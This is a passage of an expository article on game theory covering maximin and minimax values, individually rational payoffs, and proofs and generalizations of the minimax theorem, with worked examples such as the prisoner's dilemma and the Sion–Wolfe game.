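# Maximin and Minimax Values, Individually Rational Payoffs and the Folk Theorem

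## Games, equilibrium, and the maximin and minimax values

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant, or player, gets a result that depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Two numbers measure how badly a player can do when all the others try to minimize that player's payoff. The maximin value, also called the security level, is the highest payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the others do. The minimax value (often written minmax) is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible to what they do. The two values are often equal, but not always.

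The minimax value is most useful in the theory of repeated games. When the same people play a game repeatedly, they can threaten to hold any player who breaks an arrangement to that player's minimax value. This threat can sustain almost any arrangement that gives every player more than their minimax value. Results of this kind are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the first of them long before anyone wrote it up.

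### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A finite game has a list of players, a finite set of actions for each of them, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Payoffs measure how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, so if a player cares about other people, that concern is already inside the numbers. Everyone chooses at the same time. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

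| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among actions that a player makes independently of everyone else; a pure strategy puts all the probability on a single action. Players who face randomness compare expected payoffs. A *correlated strategy* is a probability distribution over combinations of actions, and players need a shared random signal to carry one out. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each player chooses an action by tossing a private fair coin, all four outcomes are equally likely and each player expects (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. If both instead watch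 the same fair coin, and only the row player defects on heads and only the column player defects on tails, each expects 2.5. Private coins cannot produce this second distribution, even if they are biased.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Some games have many, and an equilibrium need not be good for any player.

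The *feasible payoffs* are all weighted averages of the payoff combinations from the game's outcomes (the convex hull of those combinations). In the prisoner's dilemma, they fill a four-sided region with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5), and the players can reach any point in it with a correlated strategy.

In a *repeated game* the players play one such game, the stage game, round after round without end, and in the simplest version everyone sees all past actions before choosing again. A strategy is now a complete plan, with an action or a mixture for every possible history. To add up an endless stream of payoffs, theorists give each round a weight δ relative to the round before it. This discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means patient players. If u(t) is the payoff in round t, counting from 0, the average discounted payoff is

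(1 − δ) Σ δ^t u(t).

The factor (1 − δ) keeps the result on the scale of the stage game, so a player who gets 3 in every round averages 3. A player who gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round averages 5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ. This is 4.6 when δ is 0.1 but only 1.4 when δ is 0.9, because a more patient player gives less weight to the first round.

Repetition also gives the players a substitute for the shared coin. If they have no random signal that everyone sees before each round (public randomisation), they can approximate a correlated strategy by rotating through the outcomes with the right frequencies, as Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

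### Who commits first

Take one player, and write u(s, r) for that player's expected payoff when they use s and the rest use r. The two values are then

maximin value = max over own mixed strategies s of [ min over the others' actions r of u(s, r) ]

minimax value = min over the others' mixed strategies r of [ max over own actions s of u(s, r) ]

In the second formula, the other players mix independently unless an author states otherwise. The inner choice in both formulas is over pure actions only. Allowing mixtures there would not change either value, because a mixture yields an average of what its pure actions yield, and at least one of those actions does at least as well as the average.

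One can read the order of "max" and "min" as an order of commitment. For the maximin value, the player announces a mixed strategy first. The others, who know this strategy but not the action it will produce, then minimize the player's payoff. For the minimax value, the others announce first and the player best-responds. In the actual game nobody announces anything, so this interpretation of the minimax value requires a condition. Xu (2025), in *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8*, describes the value as the lowest payoff that the opponents can enforce provided that the player foresees their choice correctly and best-responds. A player who guesses wrong can get less than the minimax value.

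Replying is never worse than committing, so the maximin value never exceeds the minimax value. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, give a two-line proof for two players that works unchanged for any number. For every s and every r,

min over r′ of u(s, r′) ≤ u(s, r) ≤ max over s′ of u(s′, r).

The left end does not depend on r and the right end does not depend on s, so we can choose s to maximize the left end and r to minimize the right end. The left end then equals the maximin value, and the right end equals the minimax value.

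In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin and minimax values are both 1. The maximin value is 1 because defecting guarantees a player at least 1, and cooperating with any positive probability lowers that guarantee. The minimax value is 1 because the opponent's harshest punishment is to defect, and the player's best response is to defect too, which yields 1.

### What mixing changes

Matching pennies shows the role of randomness more clearly than the prisoner's dilemma, where neither player has any reason to keep the other guessing. Two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins 1 from the column player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose first that neither can mix. If the row player commits to a side and the column player knows it, the column player shows the other side, so the row player's pure maximin value is −1. If the column player commits first, the row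 player copies, so the row player's pure minimax value is +1.

If the players can mix, a row player who tosses the coin fairly expects 0 against either side, so the maximin value is at least 0. A column player who does the same holds the row player's expected payoff to 0, so the minimax value is at most 0. Since the maximin value cannot exceed the minimax value, both are 0. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the two values are equal in every finite two-player game with mixing, but with three or more players they can differ even when everyone mixes.

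A second game, which Xu sets as an exercise, separates pure from mixed punishments a little less symmetrically:

| Row player's action | Row player's payoff against L | Row player's payoff against R | Column player's payoff from L | Column player's payoff from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | −2 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| **M** | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the column player wants to hurt the row player and must pick a single column. The row player can get 1 by answering L with M or R with U, so the row player's minimax value against pure punishments is 1. Now let the column player choose L with probability q. Then U yields −2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 3q, M yields q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2, and D yields 0. U yields at most 0 when q ≥ 1/3, and M yields at most 0 when q ≤ 2/3. Any q from 1/3 to 2/3 therefore holds the row player to 0. No punishment can push the payoff lower, because D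 yields 0 against both columns, so the minimax value with mixed punishments is 0.

The row player can punish the column player in the same way. If the row player must use a single row, the best choice is D, which holds the column player to a payoff of 1, whereas U and M would each allow 2. Mixing U and M with equal probability holds the column player to an expected payoff of 0, whichever column they choose.

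This is a common pattern. Fudenberg and Maskin remark that mixed punishments often push players lower than pure ones, and the lower a threat can push someone, the more arrangements it can enforce. (There is a snag, which matters later in the theory: the row player sees L or R and does not see the coin, and so cannot tell whether the column player really mixed.)

### Individually rational payoffs

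A payoff combination is *individually rational* if it gives every player at least their minimax value, and strictly so if every player gets more. Fudenberg and Maskin reserve the term for the strict version. The name makes sense because no Nash equilibrium can pay a player less than the minimax value. In equilibrium each player best-responds to the others' mixture, and the minimax value is the lowest payoff a best response can give. The same bound holds in the repeated game, where the player can best-respond to the others' mixture in every round.

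In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's minimax value is 1. The feasible payoffs that give both players at least 1 form a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (13/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 13/3). One player can therefore get at most 13/3, or about 4.33, while the other gets at least 1. The outcome (5, 0) is feasible but lies outside this region, because the player who gets 0 could guarantee at least 1 by defecting.

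Some authors call a payoff individually rational if it is at least the player's maximin value. This idea is at least as old as von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, quotes a passage from the book in which each player in a two-player game must get at least what he can secure for himself "irrespective of what his opponent does". With two players who can mix, the maximin and minimax values are equal, so it doesn't matter which one the definition uses. With more players, the maximin value can be lower than the minimax value, and the maximin definition then includes payoffs that no equilibrium with independent mixing can deliver.

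### Whether it is reasonable to play maximin

So far the maximin value has served only as a measurement, but a player might also choose the strategy that secures it. Osborne and Rubinstein interpret this choice in two ways. The player may simply assume the worst and limit the damage, or may reason strategically and expect the opponent to reply in the opponent's own best interest. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who pursues their own interest also minimizes the player's payoff, and the two interpretations agree. In other games they differ, and the strategy makes sense only if the player is quite pessimistic.

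*One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2020) gives an example in which the row player chooses between U and D, the column player chooses between L and R, and the only equilibrium is U with L. D guarantees the row player 1, while U guarantees only 0 because the column player might choose R. A maximin row player therefore chooses D, giving up the equilibrium to insure against R, even though choosing R against U would hurt the column player too.

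In the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, this sort of caution can leave players with far less than they could have had. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, and if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Naming 2 guarantees 2, while any higher number brings 0 if the opponent names 2, so 2 is the maximin choice. Both players naming 2 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, so maximin is not the only argument for the low number. Yet two players who both name 100 get 100 each. A later 2014 version of Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* reports an online experiment by Ariel Rubinstein in which 55% of 2,985 people chose the highest number and only 13% chose 2. No money was at stake in that experiment, but Goeree and Holt found the same preference for the highest number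 when the reward for undercutting was small. When the reward was large, about 80% of their subjects chose the lowest number.

Maximin play has a much better case where it appears to cost nothing. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, work through a game that John Harsanyi discussed in the 1960s:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
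| **y** | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses x with probability 4/5 and the column player chooses x with probability 1/2. Their expected payoffs are 3/2 and 8/5, respectively. If the row player instead chooses x with probability 1/4, their expected payoff is 3/2 against either column. Likewise, a column player who chooses x with probability 2/5 gets 8/5 against either row. So each player's equilibrium payoff equals their maximin value, but the equilibrium strategies don't guarantee it. If the column player chooses y for certain, the row player's equilibrium strategy yields only 2/5.

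Harsanyi, who called such games unprofitable, thought that rational players should use their maximin strategies in them. According to Ismail, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler (1972) did not know what to recommend but found maximin preferable. By 1985 Aumann was firmer, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

But two maximin players would each have a reason to switch strategies. If the column player mixes 2/5 and 3/5, the row player gets 8/5 from y alone, which beats 3/2. Against the row player's maximin mixture, the column player gets 13/4 from x, about double the 8/5 from playing maximin. A player who is confident that the other will play maximin should therefore not play it, and only at the equilibrium does neither player have a reason to switch. Whether to play maximin thus seems to depend on how far a player trusts their own prediction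 of the other. Experiments have not settled the matter. Hargreaves Heap and Seven cite work by Morgan and Sefton (2002) in which subjects sometimes favoured maximin and sometimes the equilibrium.

*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2002) favors guaranteed payoffs because its players are software agents on a network where machines fail and no one can be sure that the other users are rational. Suppose two senders each choose between a fast line worth 1 and a slow line worth 0.8, and a line loses half its value if both choose it. In the mixed equilibrium, each sender picks the fast line with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. The maximin strategy picks the fast line with probability 4/9 and guarantees the same expected payoff whatever the other sender does.

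Tennenholtz proves that, in some games with two players and two actions each, a player's maximin value equals the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium. The result holds if no action dominates another, a player's two actions never give that player the same payoff against the same opposing action, and the player's maximin strategy is properly mixed. With row payoffs a, b in the top row and c, d in the bottom one, both values equal (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d). In a mixed equilibrium, the opponent's mixture has to leave the player indifferent between the two actions, and an opponent trying to minimize the player's payoff would use the same mixture to hold the player to the minimax value. *Maximin play in completely mixed strategic games* (Pruzhansky, 2013) builds on a similar result for games with an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability.

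The equality fails when the maximin strategy is pure. In Tennenholtz's counterexample, the row player's payoffs are 100 and 40 in the first row and 60 and 50 in the second. The most the row player can guarantee is 50, by always choosing the second row, while the payoff in the only equilibrium is 52. Someone worried about unreliable opponents might gladly accept this small loss.

Ismail's 2014 objection cuts deeper. Take a game like Harsanyi's, in which the maximin strategies guarantee the equilibrium payoffs of 3 and 4, and give each player one more action, "trick". Whoever plays trick gets 0. An opponent who sticks to one of the old actions gets slightly less than 0, and an opponent who also plays trick gets 0. The old equilibrium survives, since nobody wants to swap 3 or 4 for 0. But the old actions no longer guarantee anything positive, and the new maximin strategy is trick itself. Two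 cautious players now get 0 each, all because of an action that neither would have had any reason to take. Ismail's remedy is to keep the worst-case reasoning but count only those departures from an agreement by which the other player would gain. (The minimax values drop to 0 as well. In a repeated game that would be good news for anyone in need of a threat.)

Both sides of this argument compare the equilibrium payoff with what maximin *guarantees*. Hargreaves Heap and Seven object that a maximin player often gets more than the guarantee, and that actual payoffs are what people care about. In one of their games the payoffs only rank the outcomes and the players use pure strategies. The game looks the same from both sides, so the table gives only the row player's payoffs:

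| | against x | against y | against z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| **y** | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **z** | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The maximin action is z, which never yields less than 4. Two maximin players get 6 each, whereas the only pure equilibrium, y against y, gives 5 each. When the two types meet, the maximin player gets 4 and the equilibrium player gets 3. Even an opponent who knows that z is coming and best-responds with x gets only 7, while the maximin player gets 8. This last comparison is weaker support for maximin than it seems, because the best responder cares about getting 7 instead of 6 and has no reason to mind that the other player got 8. That objection doesn't affect the first comparison, in which each maximin player gets more than an equilibrium player does. In another of their examples, with mixed strategies and ordinary numerical payoffs, two maximin players average 6.125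 each and the unique equilibrium gives 5.75.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when each player has two actions, a pair of maximin strategies never gives both players more than every equilibrium does. Once one player has a third action, some games do have such a pair, and its advantage survives small changes to the payoffs. But across all symmetric three-action games with ranked payoffs, they find that neither maximin nor equilibrium play does better on balance.

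They also raise a more mundane problem with games that have several equilibria. In one of their games each player can guarantee 2, and the two equilibria pay (4, 2) and (3, 5). If one player aims for the first equilibrium and the other for the second, both get 0. Players who pick between the two at random average 1.75, less than the 2 each could have guaranteed. The rule that equilibrium never pays less than the maximin value protects players only if they play the same equilibrium.

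## When maximin equals minimax

In every two-player game so far, the maximin and minimax values coincided once both players could mix. Von Neumann's theorem of 1928 shows that this was no accident. Take a table with m rows and n columns, where a(i, j) is the row player's payoff when row i meets column j. If the row player chooses rows with probabilities x₁, …, xₘ and the column player chooses columns with probabilities y₁, …, yₙ, the row player's expected payoff is

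u(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ a(i, j) yⱼ.

Von Neumann proved that, for every such table,

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ].

When maximin equals minimax, the shared number is the *value* of the game. A row strategy x that guarantees the value and a column strategy y that holds the row player to it form a *saddle point*, meaning that changing x alone cannot raise the row player's payoff and changing y alone cannot lower it. In a zero-sum game, a saddle point is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

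Von Neumann's proof was topological. According to *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs* (Simons, 1995), Jean Ville found the first elementary proof in 1938, and von Neumann and Morgenstern used it in their 1944 book. The proof below is also elementary. It follows the argument for a more general theorem in *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (Bao, Mordukhovich and Nam, 2024), but covers only finite games.

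### A proof with a separating hyperplane

The maximin value v never exceeds the minimax value, so to prove they are equal we only need to show that the minimax value is at most v. This holds if, for every number α > v, the column player has a mixed strategy that keeps the row player's payoff below α.

Each mixed strategy x of the row player has an expected payoff against each of the n columns. Subtracting α from these payoffs gives the coordinates of a point z(x) in n-dimensional space. C is the set of all these points. The coordinates are linear in x, so the mixtures of any two strategies give all the points on the segment joining their two points. C is therefore convex, which means that it contains the segment between any two of its points. It is also closed and bounded.

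Let P be the set of points with no negative coordinate. C and P are disjoint, because a point in both would come from a row strategy that earns at least α against every column. The row player can guarantee at most v, which is less than α.

Let c in C and p in P be a pair of points as close together as possible, and let β = p − c. The nearest point of P to c is c with its negative coordinates replaced by 0, so βⱼ equals −cⱼ where cⱼ is negative, and 0 elsewhere. No coordinate of β is negative, and at least one is positive because C and P do not meet, so c lies outside P.

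The next claim is that Σ βⱼzⱼ is negative for every point z in C. Suppose that some z in C had a larger sum than c does. The segment from c to z lies inside C, and it would set off at an acute angle to the arrow β, so a short step along it would reach a point of C closer to p than c is. That contradicts the choice of c. Every z in C therefore satisfies

Σ βⱼzⱼ ≤ Σ βⱼcⱼ = −Σ βⱼ² < 0.

The flat surface Σ βⱼzⱼ = 0, called the separating hyperplane, has C strictly on one side and P on the other.

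All that remains is to see β as a strategy. Divide its coordinates by their sum, and they become probabilities y₁, …, yₙ over the columns. Dividing by a positive number does not change any sign, so for every row strategy x

Σ yⱼ (u(x, j) − α) < 0, which is the same as u(x, y) < α.

So y holds the row player below α, and the proof is complete. (In matching pennies, C is a segment that slopes down at 45 degrees just below the origin. The arrow from it to P has two equal coordinates, and y is the toss of a fair coin.)

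A shorter proof uses Nash's theorem. Suppose the column player's payoff is −u, and let (x, y) be a Nash equilibrium. The row player cannot get more than the equilibrium payoff against y, so the minimax value is at most that payoff. The column player cannot push the row player's payoff below the equilibrium payoff against x, so the maximin value is at least that payoff. Since the maximin value never exceeds the minimax value, the two are equal. This proof still depends on a fixed-point theorem, which is used to prove Nash's theorem. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, divides earlier proofs into those that use separation and those that use fixed points.

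### Opponents who are not enemies

The proof never uses the column player's payoffs. A player's maximin and minimax values depend only on that player's own payoffs, so the theorem covers every finite two-player game, zero-sum or not. The row player's value is the same as in a zero-sum game where the row player's payoffs are unchanged and the column player tries only to minimize them. The column player's value can be found the same way, with the roles exchanged.

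In Harsanyi's game from the previous section, each player's equilibrium strategy is also the punishment for the other player. The column player's equilibrium mixture holds the row player to 3/2, exactly what the row player's maximin mixture guarantees. Likewise, the row player's equilibrium mixture holds the column player to 8/5, the column player's maximin value.

Each player has one mixture for protecting themselves and another for hurting the opponent. In a zero-sum game, a single strategy serves both purposes. Von Neumann's theorem shows that the column player has a mixture that holds the row player to exactly the payoff the row player can guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect that a real column player would want to use it.

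The column player here is also a single person, who can choose any probabilities over the columns. If each column stood for a combination of actions by several opponents, they might not be able to produce the distribution y in the last step by mixing independently.

### What the theorem needs

In Ishihara (2017), *A constructive proof of the minimax theorem*, the finite theorem comes with a list of the properties that hold in it. The strategy sets are convex and compact (for sets of finite dimension, compact means closed and bounded). The payoff is continuous. It is also concave in the maximizer's strategy and convex in the minimizer's. A function f is *convex* in y if it never rises above the straight line between two of its values:

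f(x, t y₁ + (1 − t) y₂) ≤ t f(x, y₁) + (1 − t) f(x, y₂) for all t between 0 and 1.

It is concave if the reverse inequality holds. A linear payoff is both.

These properties serve different purposes. In matching pennies without mixing, each player's strategy set consists of two isolated points, so it is not convex, and the maximin value is −1 while the minimax value is +1.

Compactness fails when two players each name a positive whole number and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Whatever mixture the row player announces, the column player can name a number so large that the row player almost certainly loses, so the maximin value is −1. By the same reasoning, the minimax value is +1. Méndez-Naya (1996) proved that a game may have no value, even with mixing and a continuous payoff, when the players choose from intervals that lack their right endpoint. Sion showed that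 it is enough for one of the two strategy sets to be compact. For example, if the row player may not go above 100, the column player names 101, and both values are −1.

### From linear payoffs to convexlike ones

In many games, players choose a quantity, such as a price or a position. Whether the maximin and minimax values agree without randomization can then depend on the shape of the payoff. Sion thinks Max Shiffman was the first, in 1949, to consider payoffs that are concave in x and convex in y but not linear.

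Bao and colleagues show how to adapt the separation proof. When the column player has infinitely many strategies, compactness of the row player's set lets them replace those strategies with a finite list y₁, …, yₙ such that no x earns α against every yⱼ. The set C may no longer be convex, so they use its convex hull, which is still disjoint from P. If an average of several points of C lay in P, then by concavity the correspondingly averaged row strategy would earn at least α against every yⱼ, a contradiction. Separation then yields weights on the list as before. The column player can play the weighted average of the yⱼ instead of randomizing with these weights, because that average is itself a strategy and, by convexity, gives the row player no more than randomizing would.

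Sion's theorem weakens the conditions further, from convexity and concavity to quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity. A function is *quasi-convex* in y if, between any two points, it never rises above the higher of its values at those points. Equivalently, for every x and every number c, the strategies y that hold the payoff to c or less form a convex set. A function is *quasi-concave* in x if, for every y and every c, the strategies x that give a payoff of at least c form a convex set. The square root of y on the interval from 0 to 1 is quasi-convex because it is increasing, even though it is concave rather than convex.

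For such functions, the payoff at an average can exceed the average of the payoffs, so the separation proof fails. Nikaido (1954), in *On von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, instead used a fixed-point theorem, which required the payoff to be continuous in each variable. Sion also relaxed the continuity requirement, assuming convex compact strategy sets and a payoff that is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in x, and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in y. Upper semicontinuity means that the set of x with payoff at least c is closed for every c, so the function may jump but must take the higher value at the jump. Lower semicontinuity requires it to take the lower value.

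Sion's proof is by contradiction. Suppose some number c lies strictly between the two values. Then every x has a reply y that pushes the payoff below c, and every y has a reply x that lifts it above c. By compactness, finitely many replies on each side are enough. Sion trims the two lists against each other until every remaining reply is needed. A lemma of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz, together with some geometry, then produces a single x₀, an average of the listed x's, whose payoff is below c against every listed y. By quasi-convexity, it is also below c against every average of those y's. In the same way, there is a y₀, an average of the listed y's, against which every average of the listed x's has a payoff above c. So f(x₀, y₀) is both below and above c, which is impossible. Simons reports that mathematicians long believed the theorem needed this lemma or a fixed-point theorem,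 until Ghouila-Houri proved it in 1966 from a simple combinatorial property of convex sets.

Ky Fan weakened convexity in another direction. His condition makes sense even where "between" has no meaning. In Fan's *Minimax Theorems*, a report of December 1952 that he published as a paper in 1953, a payoff is convex in y if for any y₁ and y₂ and any t between 0 and 1 there is some y₃ such that

f(x, y₃) ≤ t f(x, y₁) + (1 − t) f(x, y₂) for every x.

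Later authors call this *convexlike*, and the mirror-image condition on x *concavelike*. Convexlike means that for any mixture of two strategies, the minimizer has a single strategy that does at least as well. The prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions with only two actions per player. Defecting always leaves the opponent with less than cooperating does, so it is at least as harsh as any mixture of the two, and it always earns the defector more. Mixing therefore didn't change the values there, although it did in matching pennies.

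Fan's main theorem gives equality for payoffs that are concavelike in x and convexlike in y if one player's strategy set is compact and the payoff is semicontinuous in that player's variable. When both sets are compact and the payoff is semicontinuous in both variables, he has a quick proof. Pick finitely many strategies from each side. They form an ordinary payoff table, for which von Neumann's theorem supplies an optimal mixture on each side. Fan replaces each mixture by a single strategy that does at least as well, and the result is a pair (x₀, y₀) such that

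f(xᵢ, y₀) ≤ f(x₀, yₖ) for every listed xᵢ and yₖ.

So the payoff from any listed x against y₀ is no greater than the payoff from x₀ against any listed y. Fan proves that, under these continuity assumptions, the two values are equal if and only if such a pair exists for every choice of finite lists.

Neither Sion's condition nor Fan's implies the other. A payoff that depends only on y, and rises and falls several times, is convexlike because y₃ can always be the lowest point, but it is not quasi-convex. For the opposite case, suppose the column player chooses y from 0 to 1 and the row player chooses one of the two ends. The row player gets 0 if y is at that end and 1 otherwise. This payoff is quasi-convex in y, since a single point is a convex set. It is not convexlike, because a coin toss between the two ends gives the row player 1/2 on average whichever end they choose, and no single y gives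 them 1/2 or less in both cases.

Simons points out that combining the two ideas gives a condition that is too weak, even with the best possible continuity. The combined condition requires only a y₃ that is never worse for the minimizer than the worse of y₁ and y₂, and every game satisfies this because y₃ can be y₁.

The names and dates given to these theorems vary a little between sources. Simons dates the linear case to von Neumann's 1928 paper and the quasi-concave, quasi-convex case with continuous payoffs to a 1937 paper, while Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, credit the 1928 paper with both. Bru, de Siqueira Pedra and Lopes (2026), in *Abstract Theory of Bogoliubov Linearizations with Application to Nonlinear Thermodynamic Formalism*, name a version with semicontinuous convex and concave payoffs after von Neumann.

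### Weak convexity and a game of pursuit

If "weak convexity" means quasi-convexity or Fan's convexlike condition, the minimax equality holds under the assumptions above. In optimization, however, the term has a different meaning. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) gives the standard definition, under which a function φ is λ-weakly convex if φ(y) + (λ/2)‖y‖² is convex. For a smooth function of one variable, this means that the second derivative never falls below −λ, so the function may curve downward, but not too sharply.

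That is not enough for the minimax equality. Let two players each choose a point between 0 and 1, with payoff

f(x, y) = −(x − y)².

The maximizer chooses x to be close to y, and the minimizer chooses y to be far from x. If x is chosen first, the minimizer picks the farther endpoint, so the maximizer's best choice is the midpoint, and the maximin value is −(1/2)² = −1/4. If y is chosen first, the maximizer can set x = y whatever y is, so the minimax value is 0.

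Both strategy sets are convex and compact, f is continuous, and f is concave in x. The trouble is in y. When x = 1/2, the choices of y that hold the payoff to −1/4 or less are 0 and 1 and nothing between them. These two points do not form a convex set, so f is not quasi-convex in y. Yet f is weakly convex in y with λ = 2, since adding y² gives

−(x − y)² + y² = 2xy − x²,

which is linear in y. A payoff can therefore be concave in x and weakly convex in y and still leave a gap of 1/4.

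Weak convexity excludes very little, in fact. *First-order Convergence Theory for Weakly-Convex-Weakly-Concave Min-max Problems* (2018) includes a proof that every payoff whose slope in each variable changes at a bounded rate is weakly convex in one variable and weakly concave in the other. This makes the condition convenient for studying algorithms and useless for guaranteeing a value. A newer notion does not help either. *Weak Quasi-Convexity* (2026) introduces a class of functions that contains all weakly convex ones, so f belongs to it too. (Weakly convex and quasi-convex functions, by contrast, are independent classes, and neither contains the other.)

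Randomization does help. If the minimizer chooses y = 0 and y = 1 with equal probability, the maximizer's expected payoff is

−½x² − ½(1 − x)² = −1/4 − (x − 1/2)².

This payoff is at most −1/4, which the maximizer gets by standing in the middle, so the minimax value falls to −1/4. By concavity, a random x never does better than its average, so the maximin value stays at −1/4 and the gap closes.

Allowing mixed strategies gives many other games a value too, because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities whatever the shape of the original payoff function. Ville proved that every game on the unit square with a continuous payoff has a value in mixed strategies. Irving Glicksberg showed that upper or lower semicontinuity is enough when the strategy sets are compact.

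### When jumps remove the value

Without mixing, a single discontinuity in the payoff can make maximin smaller than minimax. In Sion's example, both players choose a number between 0 and 1. The maximizer gets 0 if x is below 1/2 and y = 0, or if x is at least 1/2 and y = 1, and gets 1 otherwise. A minimizer who knows x can hold the payoff to 0 by choosing 0 or 1, so maximin is 0. A maximizer who knows y can always get 1, so minimax is 1. The payoff is quasi-concave in x and quasi-convex in y, and the only condition that fails is upper semicontinuity in x. Against y = 1, the maximizer gets 1 for every x below 1/2 but 0 at 1/2 itself. With mixing, both values become 1/2, which each player can secure by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability.

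Sion and Philip Wolfe had published a game in 1957 that mixing does not rescue. Again both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and the maximizer's payoff is

- −1 if x < y < x + 1/2,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2,
- +1 otherwise.

The minimizer thus wants to be above x, but by less than 1/2. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, note that one can interpret this as a contest over two battlefields in which one side has a head start. The maximizer can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability:

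| | y = 0 | 0 < y < 1/2 | y = 1/2 | 1/2 < y < 1 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 0** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **x = 1/2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **x = 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

No mixture guarantees the maximizer more than 1/3 on average. If the mixture puts probability at most 1/3 on numbers below 1/2, the minimizer chooses y = 1. The maximizer then wins only with a number below 1/2 and gets at most 1/3 on average. If the mixture puts probability more than 1/3 on those numbers, the minimizer chooses a y just below 1/2, close enough that more than 1/3 of the probability still lies below y. The maximizer then loses with probability above 1/3 and gets less than 1/3 on average.

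The minimizer can hold the maximizer to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and no mixture does better. If a mixture puts at most 4/7 on y = 1, the maximizer gets at least 3/7 from x = 1. If it puts more than 4/7 there and at most 1/7 on numbers below 1/2, x = 0 yields more than 4/7 − 1/7 = 3/7. If it puts more than 4/7 on y = 1 and also more than 1/7 below 1/2, less than 2/7 remains for the numbers from 1/2 up to but not including 1, so an x just below 1/2 yields more than 1/7 + 4/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

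So the maximin value is 1/3 and the minimax value is 3/7, even with all mixed strategies available. In both arguments the player who replies may need a number just below 1/2, and how close it must be depends on the mixture the other player has announced. There is no closest number below 1/2 to commit to in advance. The gap between the two values depends on the discontinuity in the payoff. As doc.surf's *game without a value* explains, replacing the zeros on both lines y = x and y = x + 1/2 by +1 makes the payoff upper semicontinuous, and replacing them by −1 makes it lower semicontinuous. Either way, Glicksberg's theorem then gives the game a value.

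Restricting both players to the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 makes the game finite, so it has a value by von Neumann's theorem. That value depends on the grid, however, and does not settle what the original game is worth. Aspect and Ewerhart found a value of 2/5 for every even n from 4 up and 3/7 for every odd n from 5 up. When n is odd, the grid contains no pair with y = x + 1/2. When they restored a line of ties at the nearest grid points, the value became 1/3 or 1/2, depending on which player the rounding favoured. The payoff changes shrink away as the grid gets finer, but the value of 1/2 remains, and it is higher than even the minimax value of the original game.

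## Why the two values differ with three or more players

Von Neumann's theorem is about a single opponent. If player 1 instead faces players 2 and 3, who mix independently, the probability of any pair of their actions is the product of the two actions' probabilities. Such a distribution is called a *product distribution*, and most distributions over pairs of actions are not product distributions.

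Suppose each opponent picks the number 1 or 2. Player 2 picks 1 with probability p, and player 3 picks 1 with probability q. The pairs (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2) then have probabilities

pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q).

When two opponents randomize independently between actions 1 and 2, the probability of (1, 1) times the probability of (2, 2) equals the probability of (1, 2) times the probability of (2, 1). Playing (1, 1) for certain meets this condition, as does playing (2, 2) for certain, because both products are 0. A fair coin toss between (1, 1) and (2, 2) fails it, because the first product is 1/4 and the second is 0. The set of product distributions is therefore not convex, since it contains these two points but not their midpoint. Von Neumann's theorem assumes convex strategy sets, so it does not cover opponents who are limited to product distributions.

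### Opponents with a hidden signal

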